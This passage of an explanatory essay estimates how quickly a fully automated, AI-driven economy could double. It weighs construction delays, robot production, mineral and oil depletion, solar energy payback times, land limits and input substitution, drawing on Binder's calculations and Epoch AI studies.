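*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses average delays of six months for structures and one month for equipment. An average delay is about half the construction time, because builders don't use all the materials on the first day. If a factory takes a year to build, the first steel is used a year before the factory is finished, and the last fittings just before. With delays of a little over a month for equipment and two years for structures, the maximum growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.48, before any allowance for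 costlier mining and energy. At that rate, the economy would still double in 1.4 years.

Delays add more time during the transition. The next table shows how long utilities take to double and how much longer they take to double again, assuming that plants run around the clock and all new capital has the same delay.

| Largest share of output invested | No delay | Half-year delay | One-year delay |
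|---|---|---|---|
| About 70% or more | 2.4 years, then 1.4 | 4.1 years, then 1.9 | 5.6 years, then 2.2 |
| 50% | 2.6 years, then 1.9 | 4.3 years, then 2.3 | 5.8 years, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8 years, then 2.8 | 5.3 years, then 3.2 | 6.7 years, then more than 3 |

A half-year delay postpones the first doubling by about 1.7 years. The delays add up because a new power plant needs equipment from a new machinery factory, which someone must build first.

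Binder's four-year estimate matches the half-year column, so it also assumes that plants run around the clock from the start. If plants ran only as much as they do now, the first doubling would take 4.3 years even without delays, and probably six or more with delays.

### How long does building take?

Six months is a reasonable average delay for a Chinese factory but short for most Western projects. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) find that companies in China can build a factory in six to nine months, though ten to twelve is more usual. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is quicker. Ford switched its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten months.

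| Project | Construction time |
|---|---|
| Car or robot factory, China | 6–12 months |
| Car or robot factory, most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Large gas power plant | 2–3 years |
| Nuclear reactor, China | 5–6 years |
| Nuclear reactor, United States (Vogtle 3, Georgia) | 10 years |
| Chip plant, Japan (TSMC, Kumamoto) | 2 years 8 months to mass production |
| Chip plant, United States (TSMC, Arizona) | About 3½ years to mass production |
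| Mine | 2.6 years on average, after more than a decade of exploration and planning |

The rule that the average delay is half the construction time gives too low a figure when a plant needs long testing. Tesla's factory in Shanghai took 168 days to build, but Denain and Rivière count eight months from groundbreaking to the first trial cars. During the last two or three months, most of the investment was already in place and producing nothing. The average delay was therefore about five or six months, close to Binder's assumption. In a chip plant, engineers spend a year or more installing and adjusting machines after the building is complete, so the average delay is much longer.

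A version of Binder's calculation with a separate delay for each industry gives a maximum growth rate of 0.68. It assumes central cost estimates for robots and computing, plants running around the clock, AI removing all the time spent on permits, and builders matching the fastest projects on record. Some steps would still take time however many robots worked on them. Concrete has to harden, for example, and an advanced chip now spends about three months in production.

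Construction times also affect which technologies builders would choose in a fast-growing economy. At a growth rate of 0.59, a dollar tied up for a year could otherwise have become $1.80. If builders spend evenly over the construction period, a solar farm that takes six months costs the economy about 1.2 times what they spend, counting forgone growth. A reactor that takes six years costs more than nine times what they spend. Builders would therefore favour power plants they could finish quickly, even if those plants cost more to build.

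### Queues and build times

Buyers often wait far longer for equipment than the equipment takes to build. A large transformer takes about three months to build, but in recent years customers have waited two years or more for delivery. GE Vernova, a leading maker of gas turbines, ended 2025 with roughly 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations and planned to make about 20 gigawatts a year. At that pace, a new customer would wait about four years.

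A queue is evidence that an industry has too little capacity. The transition model already accounts for this shortage by limiting each industry to the capital it owns. Adding a four-year wait for turbines to the time it takes to build a power plant would therefore count the same shortage twice. If turbine makers doubled their capacity, the wait would halve, but each turbine would still take as long to make.

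The memory-chip shortage of 2026 shows that capacity can be slow to grow even when customers will pay for it. SK Hynix, one of the three companies that dominate the market, had sold its 2026 output by October 2025. A commenter in *AI Industrial Takeoff*, an online discussion of Binder's first calculation, calls memory a good indicator of what a "speed crunch" looks like. New memory plants take years to build, and heavy losses from a glut in 2023 have left the companies wary of expanding. Turbine makers have similar reasons for caution. GE's power business announced 12,000 job cuts in 2017 after demand collapsed. The planner in Binder's model does not account for the risk that demand will disappear before a factory opens.

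Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took about five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, compared with less than two in 2008. Much of that time is spent on studies, negotiations and permits, and some on building new lines. Robots could build the lines faster, but governments would have to change the legal process to shorten it.

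Large electricity users face similar waits, and some data centres now under construction will need as much power as a city, according to the National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI*. A company can sometimes avoid the wait by generating its own power. xAI built its first large data centre in Memphis in 122 days, using an empty factory and mobile gas turbines. This speed was possible because the building and turbines already existed, so it is a poor guide to how fast a whole country could expand.

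### How quickly could robot production grow?

Robots would be a small part of the capital in an automated economy, but the industry that makes them starts from almost nothing. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. They doubt this trend is a reliable guide, because the numbers are so small and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity. Four-legged robots are a better guide, since companies already use them for inspection and security. Production of four-legged robots was about 81,000 and doubling every ten months. Production of robotic arms, a mature product, was 570,000 and doubling only every eight years.

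Denain and Rivière look mainly at wars to see how a surge in demand might change these rates. American fighter production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War surge and 2.8-fold a year during it. In the cases they consider most comparable, annual growth multiples rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. The war in Ukraine had a weaker effect on world production of small piloted drones, whose growth rose from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year.

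Parts would be a bigger obstacle than factory space. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factories, some 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Each humanoid in the study needs six reducers of one type and four of another, and more dexterous hands would need more. The world makes about three million of the first type and two million of the second a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else used any. That is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025.

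Denain and Rivière then suppose that demand surges at the end of 2027. They consider annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, but think more than 15 million would require unusually good luck. They assume that people run the factories, so production could grow faster if robots helped build factories.

Binder's model has about 20 million robots in use after four years, which is towards the optimistic end of this range. But the early stages would not need that many. American manufacturing and construction employ about 21 million people. If one robot working day and night replaces four workers, about five million robots could do that work, though running every plant around the clock would take more robots.

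Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, reaches a much higher number by assuming that car factories are converted to make robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, each weighing 1.5 tonnes. If converted factories produced half that weight in 80-kilogram robots, they could make nearly a billion a year, and Todd thinks reaching that rate might take less than five years. He calculates that without the car factories, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years even if production doubled every year.

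The weight of metal is a poor measure of how many robots a car plant could make, because a robot has many more small moving joints than a car. Making a billion humanoids a year would take about 2,000 times the present supply of reducers. Policy Gradients' *The Robot Boom Has a Magnet Problem* calculates that the magnets in ten million robots would use about a tenth of the neodymium and praseodymium, two rare-earth metals, sold in 2024. A billion robots would use about ten times that year's sales.

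Reaching a billion within five years would also require output to grow tenfold every year. In a forum discussion of the estimate, *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd acknowledges that even wartime industry did not quite grow that fast. His 17-year figure is not a firm limit either, since humanoid production is now doubling in less than a year.

Manufacturers are still learning to make humanoid robots in quantity. In July 2026, Tesla was still installing its first dedicated production lines for the Optimus robot, according to Interesting Engineering's *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (2026). Elon Musk called Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made".

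### Can builders make up for delays by starting more projects?

Even if a mine takes three years to build, the supply of metal can double every year, provided that builders start enough mines. In an economy that doubles annually, demand in three years will be eight times what it is now, so builders start enough mines today to meet that demand and twice as many next year. Seven-eighths of all mining capacity, finished and unfinished, would be under construction at any time. The economy could afford this because Binder puts mining at only about 1% of output.

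Starting more projects helps much less at the beginning. A mine started after full automation would take at least three years to open. Until then, metal has to come from existing mines, mines already under construction, and scrap. Most large mines already run day and night, so they have less room than factories to raise output by adding shifts. Mining companies know of many undeveloped deposits, so during the early doublings they could skip much of the decade of exploration, but not the construction. Supply chains could therefore make the first doubling considerably longer and still allow later ones to be fast.

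Mine owners would also have to commit money years before demand existed. An owner who built for eight times today's demand would make a fortune if the boom continued and go bankrupt if it stopped. Government guarantees could reduce that risk, as they did when the United States built its synthetic-rubber industry during the Second World War.

Chip plants are harder to multiply because they need machines that are slow to make. The most advanced plants print circuits with lithography machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, can supply, and it makes a few dozen a year. ASML depends on precision mirrors from the German company Zeiss. Before chip makers could start eight times as many plants, ASML and Zeiss would have to expand, so the delays would come one after another.

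A commenter in *AI Industrial Takeoff* suggested that chips were a likely bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that building more capacity can compensate for long delays. The commenter answered that this depends on whether money can expand such a complex industry so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder acknowledged that he might have missed the problem because his tables combine chip making with other industries. He also thinks that if AI systems needed a thousand times more computing than a human brain, chips could slow growth substantially, though probably not for long.

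## Would energy, minerals or land hold growth back?

How much natural resources would slow an automated economy depends on the type of shortage. Robots could open mines and build power plants, but they couldn't replenish a fixed stock such as oil, which allows only a certain number of doublings. Rising costs, such as the cost of mining poorer copper ore, lower the growth rate gradually. A slow rate of reproduction limits growth from the start. If a solar farm needs a year to produce the energy used to build it, an economy that runs on such farms cannot double every month, even with abundant sunshine.

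Fast growth uses up fixed stocks quickly. A reserve that would last a thousand years at today's rate of use would last 11 years if use grew at 0.59 per year, Binder's main estimate. A reserve ten times as large would last less than four years longer. It is therefore more useful to measure a stock by how many doublings it allows than by how many years it would last at today's rate of use. A stock that would run out when the economy reached eight times its present size allows three doublings.

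### Why poorer ore needs more capital

Copper shows how depletion raises costs. The average grade of copper ore (the share of the rock that is copper) has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. At 0.5%, a mine has to dig and crush 200 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper. At 0.25% it has to handle 400 tonnes, which takes about twice as many trucks and crushers. Smelting costs stay the same, because mines first concentrate the ore to about 30% copper whatever its original grade.

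Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and equipment would take roughly as much again. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses geologists' surveys of how much copper lies at each grade to estimate how poor the ore would become.

| Size of the economy | Total copper mined | Grade of the poorest ore in use | Ore per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne of copper |
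|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 800 million tonnes | 0.5% | 200 tonnes | 1 |
| 2 times | 1,600 million | 0.37% | 270 tonnes | 1.4 times |
| 5 times | 4,000 million | 0.25% | 400 tonnes | 2.0 times |
| 10 times | 8,000 million | 0.15% | 670 tonnes | 3.3 times |

The last row is doubtful because it requires another 7,200 million tonnes of copper. Known deposits hold about 2,100 million, and estimates that include undiscovered ones reach only 5,000 to 6,000 million. Costs might also jump before the copper ran out. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner argued that below a grade of about 0.1%, copper no longer forms separate mineral grains that a mine can sift out. Its atoms sit inside the crystals of ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium are common enough that they face no such barrier.

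The rule that capital rises in proportion to the amount of rock is only approximate. Studies of the whole process from mine to metal find that costs rise more slowly than this, because smelting costs don't change. Studies of mining alone find that costs rise faster, because poorer ore often needs finer grinding.

Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium wire needs a cross-section 1.6 times as large to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors wound with aluminium are about 30% larger than those wound with copper. The Earth's crust is about 8% aluminium, so an economy that ran short of copper would mainly need more power plants to supply the electricity for smelting, which takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne.

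### Which metals would run short?

The metals that an industrial economy uses most are also among the most plentiful. The next table, also from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, shows how much more capital miners would need per tonne of metal as the economy grew. It doesn't account for better technology or substitutes.

| Metal | Economy 2 times as large | 5 times | 10 times | Possible relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
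| Iron and aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | None needed |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | None needed |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | Aluminium |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Deposits on the deep-sea floor |
| Cobalt | 1.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 | Batteries without cobalt, already common |
| Dysprosium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Weaker magnets |
| Iridium | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | Other equipment for making hydrogen |

Dysprosium helps strong magnets work at high temperatures, and robots with powerful motors might need a lot of it. It occurs mixed with other rare-earth metals, so to get enough, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times as much of those metals and throw most of them away. Ferrite magnets, the usual alternative, store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy.

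The sea floor could help with nickel and cobalt but much less with copper. One region of the Pacific holds about 270 million tonnes of nickel in loose lumps, twice the reserves on land. It also holds about 230 million tonnes of copper, only ten years of present production. No company had mined the deep sea commercially by 2025, mainly because governments had not agreed on rules.

Binder tests how much depletion would slow growth by multiplying the capital that each part of the mining industry needs. He starts from a growth rate of 0.79 per year, his figure for plants running around the clock, before accounting for construction delays.

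| Industry that needs more capital | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Iron, gold and other ores | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| Coal | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Oil and gas | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| All mining and drilling | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Metal depletion has little effect because mining is only about 1% of output, by Binder's estimate. He expects mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two or three times as much capital over the first several doublings, and mining iron about 1.5 times as much. Together, these increases would lower growth by about 0.02 and lengthen the doubling time by about a week.

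That estimate is probably somewhat low. Binder's test increases the capital that mines need but not the energy they use, although crushing more rock takes more of both. An economy that specialises in machinery would also use more metal per dollar of output than today's, so it would reach the poorer ores after fewer doublings. But even if the true reduction were several times larger, growth would remain explosive.

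### Why would oil run short before gas and coal?

Oil is harder to make last than copper because people burn most of it. They have already extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, roughly half of the recoverable supply, and about 1,500 billion remain. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that roughly a third of past consumption, 500 billion barrels, went into making the buildings and equipment that exist now. Building the same again would take another 500 billion, or 700 to 1,000 billion including fuel for transport and other uses during the boom. An economy five times as large would need 2,500 to 3,500 billion barrels, far more than remain.

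Gas would last longer, since people have used only about 16% of it. A tenfold expansion would use about 675 trillion of the remaining 790 trillion cubic metres. Coal is even more plentiful. People have mined about 400 billion tonnes, and more than 9,600 billion remain, though much of it lies deep underground. Surface mines in Wyoming and Montana produce about 12 times as much coal per hour of work as underground mines in the Appalachians.

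Oil would become expensive before it ran out. Onshore wells in the Middle East break even at about $27 a barrel, compared with about $90 in the Arctic. Factories can also make liquid fuel from coal, as Germany did in the Second World War and South Africa still does. An oil shortage would be more likely to slow growth than to stop it. In Binder's test, growth is still 0.58 per year when oil and gas need five times as much capital.

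The climate is a tighter limit than the supply of coal. The world now emits about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from fossil fuels. If emissions doubled with the economy, they would exceed 1,200 billion tonnes a year after five doublings, compared with about 1,800 billion tonnes from all the fossil fuels burned so far.

### How much would electrification slow growth?

An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels would grow more slowly at first, because solar, wind and nuclear plants need more capital for each unit of energy. *The AI Industrial Explosion* replaces every power plant in the American input-output tables with a single technology. It also switches other industries from burning fuel to using electricity, with one unit of electricity replacing three units of fuel because electric motors waste less energy than engines. Demand for electricity in the model rises by 42%.

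| Power source | Growth at 2023 costs | Growth at projected 2030 costs | Doubling time at 2030 costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present mix, mostly fossil fuels | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.88 years |
| Solar without storage | 0.61 | 0.68 | 1.0 year |
| Wind | 0.57 | 0.65 | 1.1 years |
| Nuclear | 0.48 | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries | 0.37 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |

Some of these rates are too favourable. All the rates assume that factories run day and night. Solar power can't support that without storage, and four hours of batteries would not last the night, so a purely solar grid would need more storage and would grow more slowly than the table shows. The nuclear figure leaves out construction time, which is especially long for reactors. A mixture of sources would avoid some of these problems.

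Electrification should lower Binder's main growth estimate of 0.59 per year more than he allows. He accounts for it only by doubling the capital needed for mining and drilling, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70 before delays. Modelling the switch to electricity directly gives a rate before delays of 0.45 with solar and batteries, or 0.50 with nuclear power. If the same delays apply to the solar case, growth falls to about 0.40 and the economy doubles every 1.7 years instead of 1.2. If people also consume part of the output according to Binder's saving rule, growth falls to about 0.20 and the doubling time rises to three and a half years. Binder writes that at today's production costs, an electrified economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

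Power generation becomes the slowest industry to reproduce because solar panels have to replace fuel. A gas plant burns energy that accumulated underground over millions of years, but a solar farm can supply only what its panels collect. Binder compares industries by how long each one's equipment takes to make enough of its product to replace itself, counting everything used along the supply chain. For electricity, this time rises from 0.08 years today to 1.6 years in an economy that runs on solar power, compared with 0.08 years for machine tools and 0.05 for steel. Part of the increase is an accounting effect, because electricity in the solar economy also does work that oil and gas do today.

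### Why the energy payback time caps growth

The energy payback time, the time an energy system needs to produce the energy that was used to build it, sets a limit that no other industry can relax. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day. Its payback time is ten days. If all its energy goes into making more panels, it adds a tenth of a panel each day. In general,

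maximum growth rate = 1 / energy payback time

so these panels can grow at no more than 0.1 per day. Using any of the energy for something else makes growth slower. The shortest possible doubling time is 0.693 × 10, or about seven days. It is shorter than the payback time because new panels help to make more panels before the original ones have paid for themselves.

With a payback time of 1.6 years, the cap on growth is 0.64 per year, so the economy cannot double in less than 1.1 years. To raise the cap, engineers have to use less energy per kilogram of material or fewer kilograms per watt of power.

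The laws of thermodynamics set a minimum amount of energy for turning ore into metal, which limits how much energy producers can save per kilogram. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice that minimum, and decades of engineering have barely changed the ratio. There is much more room to save energy by using less material.

### How quickly could solar power reproduce itself?

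Most of the material in a solar panel is there to help it survive outdoors for about 25 years. In a fast-growing economy, that durability would be wasteful. If the number of panels doubled every month, those more than a year old would make up less than a thousandth of the total, so it would hardly matter if they failed.

Binder has designed, on paper, a solar power system that lasts one year. Its panels are sheets of plastic film that robots unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples. Each square metre weighs about 100 grams, roughly a hundredth as much as a glass panel. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so strongly that each layer can be half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Aluminium lines carry the power, and iron-air batteries supply electricity at night. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release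 it by letting the iron rust.

With 1,000 kilometres of transmission and enough storage for the night, the system takes about 0.90 megajoules to build for each watt it delivers. A watt is one joule per second, so the system generates the energy used to build it in 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days. The panels account for about a sixth of that energy. Cables, converters and transmission lines account for almost two-thirds, so the time depends heavily on transmission distance.

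| Transmission distance | Payback without storage | Payback with storage | With storage, at the thermodynamic minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days | 9.9 days |

Over long distances, adding storage shortens the payback time. Without storage, the transmission line has to carry the midday peak and sits idle at night, so it needs about 2.5 times as much metal as a line that carries the same energy steadily.

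#### Counting the factories

These payback times leave out the energy needed to build the smelters, factories and trucks that make the system. This hardly matters in a slow economy, where the energy used to build a smelter is spread over decades of production. In an economy growing at a high rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so the energy used to build it has been spread over much less production.

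Binder measures this with a breakeven time, the time a plant has to run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. An aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes about 2.6 terajoules to build and makes metal that embodies 62 terajoules a year, so it breaks even in about 16 days. The average across all the processes is 15 days. Including the factories multiplies the energy cost by 1 + 15g, with g measured per day. The maximum growth rate is then the solution of

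g × 10.4 × (1 + 15g) = 1

which is 0.053 per day, or about 20 per year. The shortest doubling time is 13 days, compared with about a week if factories cost no energy. Allowing for the time to process materials and build the factories raises it to 16 days. Across all his designs, Binder finds limits between ten days and a month, even if materials spend 12 days in transit at every step.

Binder gets these results by assuming that robots build most factories in two or three weeks. The fastest factories in China now take about six months. If every plant took that long, the equation would give a doubling time of about a month. Binder also repeats the calculation with factories that need as much capital as today's, and gets 32 days before any delays. Combining today's factories with six-month construction would raise the limit to roughly two months. His result is therefore fairly robust to mistakes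 about the factories, even though he relied on Claude to estimate each plant's weight and construction time.

#### What isn't ready yet?

Several parts of the design don't yet exist at commercial scale. Double-layer perovskite cells have converted 28% of sunlight to electricity in laboratories, but manufacturers would have to reach about 25% in large, cheap sheets that last a year outdoors. A catalyst in the batteries has worked for hundreds of hours and would need to last for nearly nine thousand. If it failed, replacing it with a simpler catalyst would only slightly reduce the share of stored energy the batteries return, from about 55% to 50%.

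The panels would also need scarce elements. Enough panels to supply the world's present energy use of 18 terawatts would contain 1.6 million tonnes of iodine, or about 50 years of current production. Known iodine reserves would be enough for about four times that much power. After that, producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost. The design also uses caesium, which would run short at about the same point, but other perovskites may work without it.

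Even if energy production could double every few weeks, the whole economy could do so only if every other essential industry improved similarly. When Binder makes energy completely free in the American tables, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, a doubling every five and a half months. (The starting rate is higher than 0.79 because this version leaves out capital that exists only to serve human workers.) Binder thinks mining and smelting could keep up with energy, but he is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, whose long supply chains are hard to analyse from basic physics.

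### Could nanotechnology or living things grow faster?

The fastest-growing algae and photosynthetic bacteria double every couple of hours, so physics allows solar-powered machinery to copy itself far faster than any factory does. But algae don't generate electricity, build large rigid structures or send energy across a continent. They also grow that fast only while sparse. Once they fill a pond, they shade one another, and growth depends on the area of the pond instead of the number of cells.

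Advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that could assemble products molecule by molecule, might combine some of this speed with the abilities of ordinary industry. Binder leaves it out of his main estimate because it is too speculative. He argues that it would still face physical limits on storing and moving energy. A battery can hold only as much energy as its chemical bonds allow, and a wire needs a certain amount of metal however it is made. Nanotechnology that relied on overnight storage and long power lines would therefore still take weeks to double.

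If tiny machines could do all their work where the sunlight fell, the thickness of the panels would become the main limit, and Binder can't rule out doubling times of several days for energy production. This applies only to energy, and doesn't show that anyone could build such machines or that an economy could do everything it needed to without moving goods around.

### Land, water and waste heat

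Earth's fixed size would eventually stop growth at any of these speeds. The next table gives rough estimates of how far the world economy could expand before reaching each limit if it kept using resources as it does now.

| Limit | Possible size, relative to today | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Oil | About 2 times | 1 |
| Copper, including undiscovered deposits | 8 times | 3 |
| Natural gas | 8–10 times | 3 |
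| Fresh water for industry, without desalination | 12 times | 3½ |
| Solar panels on a tenth of all land | 33 times | 5 |
| Cities and industry on all habitable land | 67 times | 6 |
| Waste heat with the warming effect of doubled carbon dioxide | About 110 times | 7 |
| Solar panels on all land | 330 times | 8 |

Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between three and four doublings. Growing that much would require substitutes for oil and some of the copper, but the economy would not run out of land.

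Binder's panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre at a sunny site, averaged over day and night. Supplying 18 terawatts would take about 450,000 square kilometres, an area the size of Sweden. The best sites are sunny, empty and close to factories. As those fill up, new solar farms would need longer power lines, which would lengthen the payback time well before panels covered the land. Moving factories to deserts would reduce the need for long lines.

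Cities and industry cover only about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. Building on all of it would mean giving up farms and forests, so people would probably stop much earlier. But factories can have several storeys and stand where nobody wants to live.

Fresh water is mainly a local problem. Industry withdraws about 800 cubic kilometres a year, and accessible rivers and aquifers could supply it with perhaps 12 times that, on top of what farms and households use now. Factories can also use seawater. Desalinating enough to meet industry's current demand, at 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, would take less than 2% of the world's energy.

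Waste heat is harder to avoid because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. At present this warms the planet very little, since the 18 terawatts come to about 0.035 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. After seven doublings of energy use, it would be about 4.5 watts, slightly more than the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. After ten, it would be about 36 watts, enough to make much of the planet uninhabitable.

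Solar power adds less heat than nuclear power or fossil fuels if the panels cover dark ground, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. On bright desert sand, panels absorb more sunlight than the sand did, and the extra heat could be about as large as the electricity they deliver. People could compensate by making other surfaces more reflective. Otherwise, growth beyond about seven doublings would have to use much less energy per unit of output or happen off Earth.

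#### Would fixed inputs slow growth sooner?

Erdil and Besiroglu consider the objection that land, energy and other inputs might prevent explosive growth. They first note that growth has sped up about thirtyfold since the farming era, and that one major new bottleneck appeared in that time, when population growth slowed. If bottlenecks arrive at that rate, there is about a 40% chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold again. A single case is very weak evidence for that rate, and they use the estimate only as a starting point.

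They then estimate that sunlight could supply about a thousand times present energy use and that built-up land could expand nearly a hundredfold. Their figure for present energy use, about 40 terawatts, is twice the usual one, but correcting it adds only one doubling. They conclude that output could grow at least a hundredfold, which would allow explosive growth if full automation took 20 years or less. The true limit is just under 18 years, since growing a hundredfold in 20 years means averaging 26% a year rather than 30%.

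Fixed inputs could slow growth before they run out, because an economy with more machines on the same land gets less from each machine. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth can keep accelerating only if doubling all the reproducible inputs raises output by at least 60%, with better technology making up the difference. They think land, energy and slow investment are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, partly because adding digital workers could cause such growth for a time even if doubling the inputs raised output by less than 60%.

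Land could have only a weak effect on growth. If land earns 5% of all income and the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is 1, doubling all the other inputs raises output by 93%. After seven doublings, each machine produces about 22% less than at the start, which slows growth noticeably but doesn't end it. For the gain from doubling to fall to 60%, land and natural resources would have to earn about a third of all income. If the elasticity were below 1, their share would rise towards that level as they became scarcer.

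## Can plentiful inputs replace scarce ones?

Land is only one of the inputs that might grow more slowly than the rest of an automated economy. How much such an input slows growth depends on its share of costs and on how easily other inputs can replace it.

Suppose that a scarce input makes up 5% of costs and its supply grows by 3% a year, while every other input doubles each year. After five years the economy has 32 times as much of everything else but only 1.16 times as much of the scarce input. With a weight of 0.05 on the scarce input and an elasticity of substitution of one half, the CES formula gives

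output = 1 / (0.95/32 + 0.05/1.16) = 13.7 times its starting level

| Elasticity | Output after 5 years | Output after 10 years | Growth in the fifth year | Growth in the tenth year | Scarce input's share of costs after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.16 times | 1.34 times | 3% | 3% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 13.7 times | 26 times | 43% | 5% | 59% |
| 1 | 27 times | 735 times | 93% | 93% | 5% |

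At an elasticity of 0, output can grow no faster than the scarce input. At 0.5, the shortage hardly matters at first. Output grows by 91% in the first year and reaches 3.5 times its starting level after two years, compared with 3.7 times at an elasticity of 1. But output can never exceed 20 times the supply of the scarce input, and growth drops below 30% in the sixth year. We could therefore learn little about the correct elasticity from the early years of a boom.

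The example overstates output in the middle row because it assumes the other inputs keep doubling regardless of output. In a real economy, machines are part of output, so once output growth slowed, the supply of machines would grow more slowly too.

### Which substitutions do the growth estimates assume?

Estimates of how fast an automated economy could grow depend on at least five assumptions about substitution. Some make the estimates too high and others too low.

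| Substitution | How the estimates treat it | Optimistic or cautious? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots for workers | One $30,000 robot does the work of about four employees | Optimistic about price and speed, cautious about design | Robots work slowly, break down often or stand idle at night |
| Computing for thought | One server does the thinking of about 130 employees | Could be wrong in either direction | AI systems need far more computing than a brain does |
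| One material for another | None: each industry keeps its 2017 recipe | Cautious | The economy can't make more of some essential input |
| Electricity for fuel | One unit of electricity replaces three units of fuel | Optimistic for furnaces and chemical plants | Industry saves less energy by switching |
| Capital for land | Land is free, or other inputs replace it fairly easily | Reasonable at first, optimistic later | Good sites run out and land takes a rising share of costs |

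Binder's calculation uses humanoid robots because they fit into jobs designed for people. This is a cautious choice, since special-purpose machines would often be cheaper. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of deliveries, for which a self-driving vehicle makes more sense than a humanoid driver. The quality of robot hands may also matter less than it seems to. Binder points out that amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch, and that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s. These cases show that crude hands can do skilled work under good control, but not that they can do it as fast as ordinary hands. A robot that works at half a person's speed replaces two employees instead of four.

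For thinking, the main uncertainty is how much computing AI systems would need. Binder regards the estimate of the human brain's computing power as a loose upper bound, because specialised AI systems already do many tasks with less. That is plausible for translation or routine programming, but nobody has measured how much a system that can do every job would need. If the estimate is right, electricity would not be much of an obstacle, because a server uses about 12 kilowatts, or roughly 90 watts for each employee it replaces.

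How much fixed recipes limit growth depends on whether the economy can make more of every input. In Binder's calculation it can, so all the inputs grow together and growth continues, though more slowly because no industry can save on an input that has become expensive. If the economy could not make more of one essential input, the same recipes would hold the whole economy to that input's growth rate, as in the top row of the first table. Erdil and Besiroglu assume an elasticity of 1 between workers and conventional capital, which is more optimistic than assuming fixed recipes.

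The three-to-one ratio for electricity is about right for vehicles, since an electric car uses roughly a third as much energy as a petrol car. Switching to electricity would save much less energy in a furnace that already turns most of its fuel into useful heat. If a unit of electricity replaced only 1.5 units of fuel on average, demand for electricity would rise by 84% instead of the 42% in Binder's model. Some industries also use fuel as an ingredient. Steelmakers, for example, use carbon from coal to remove oxygen from iron ore. In a reply to a comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder mentions hydrogen as a possible substitute for fossil fuels. Industry would need far more equipment than it has now to replace them with hydrogen.

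The best precedent for replacing land with capital is the Industrial Revolution. Population, wages and the capital stock all grew quickly after 1750, which should have made land scarcer and rents much higher. According to *Explosive growth from substitution*, a blog post about a study of the period, rents stayed nearly flat because coal and steam engines replaced firewood, animals and the land that supplied them. An economy that switched from fossil fuels to solar power would again collect its energy from land. But Binder's panels would deliver about 40 watts per square metre, while managed woodland yields less than one, so the economy could grow a lot before land became as scarce as it was in 1750.

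Economic models often let the user decide how well plentiful inputs can replace scarce ones. *GATE* (2025) describes Epoch AI's growth model, which includes an optional input that nobody can accumulate, such as land or natural resources. The paper lists as a weakness the model's limited flexibility in representing how well other inputs can replace this one.

### What have economists measured?

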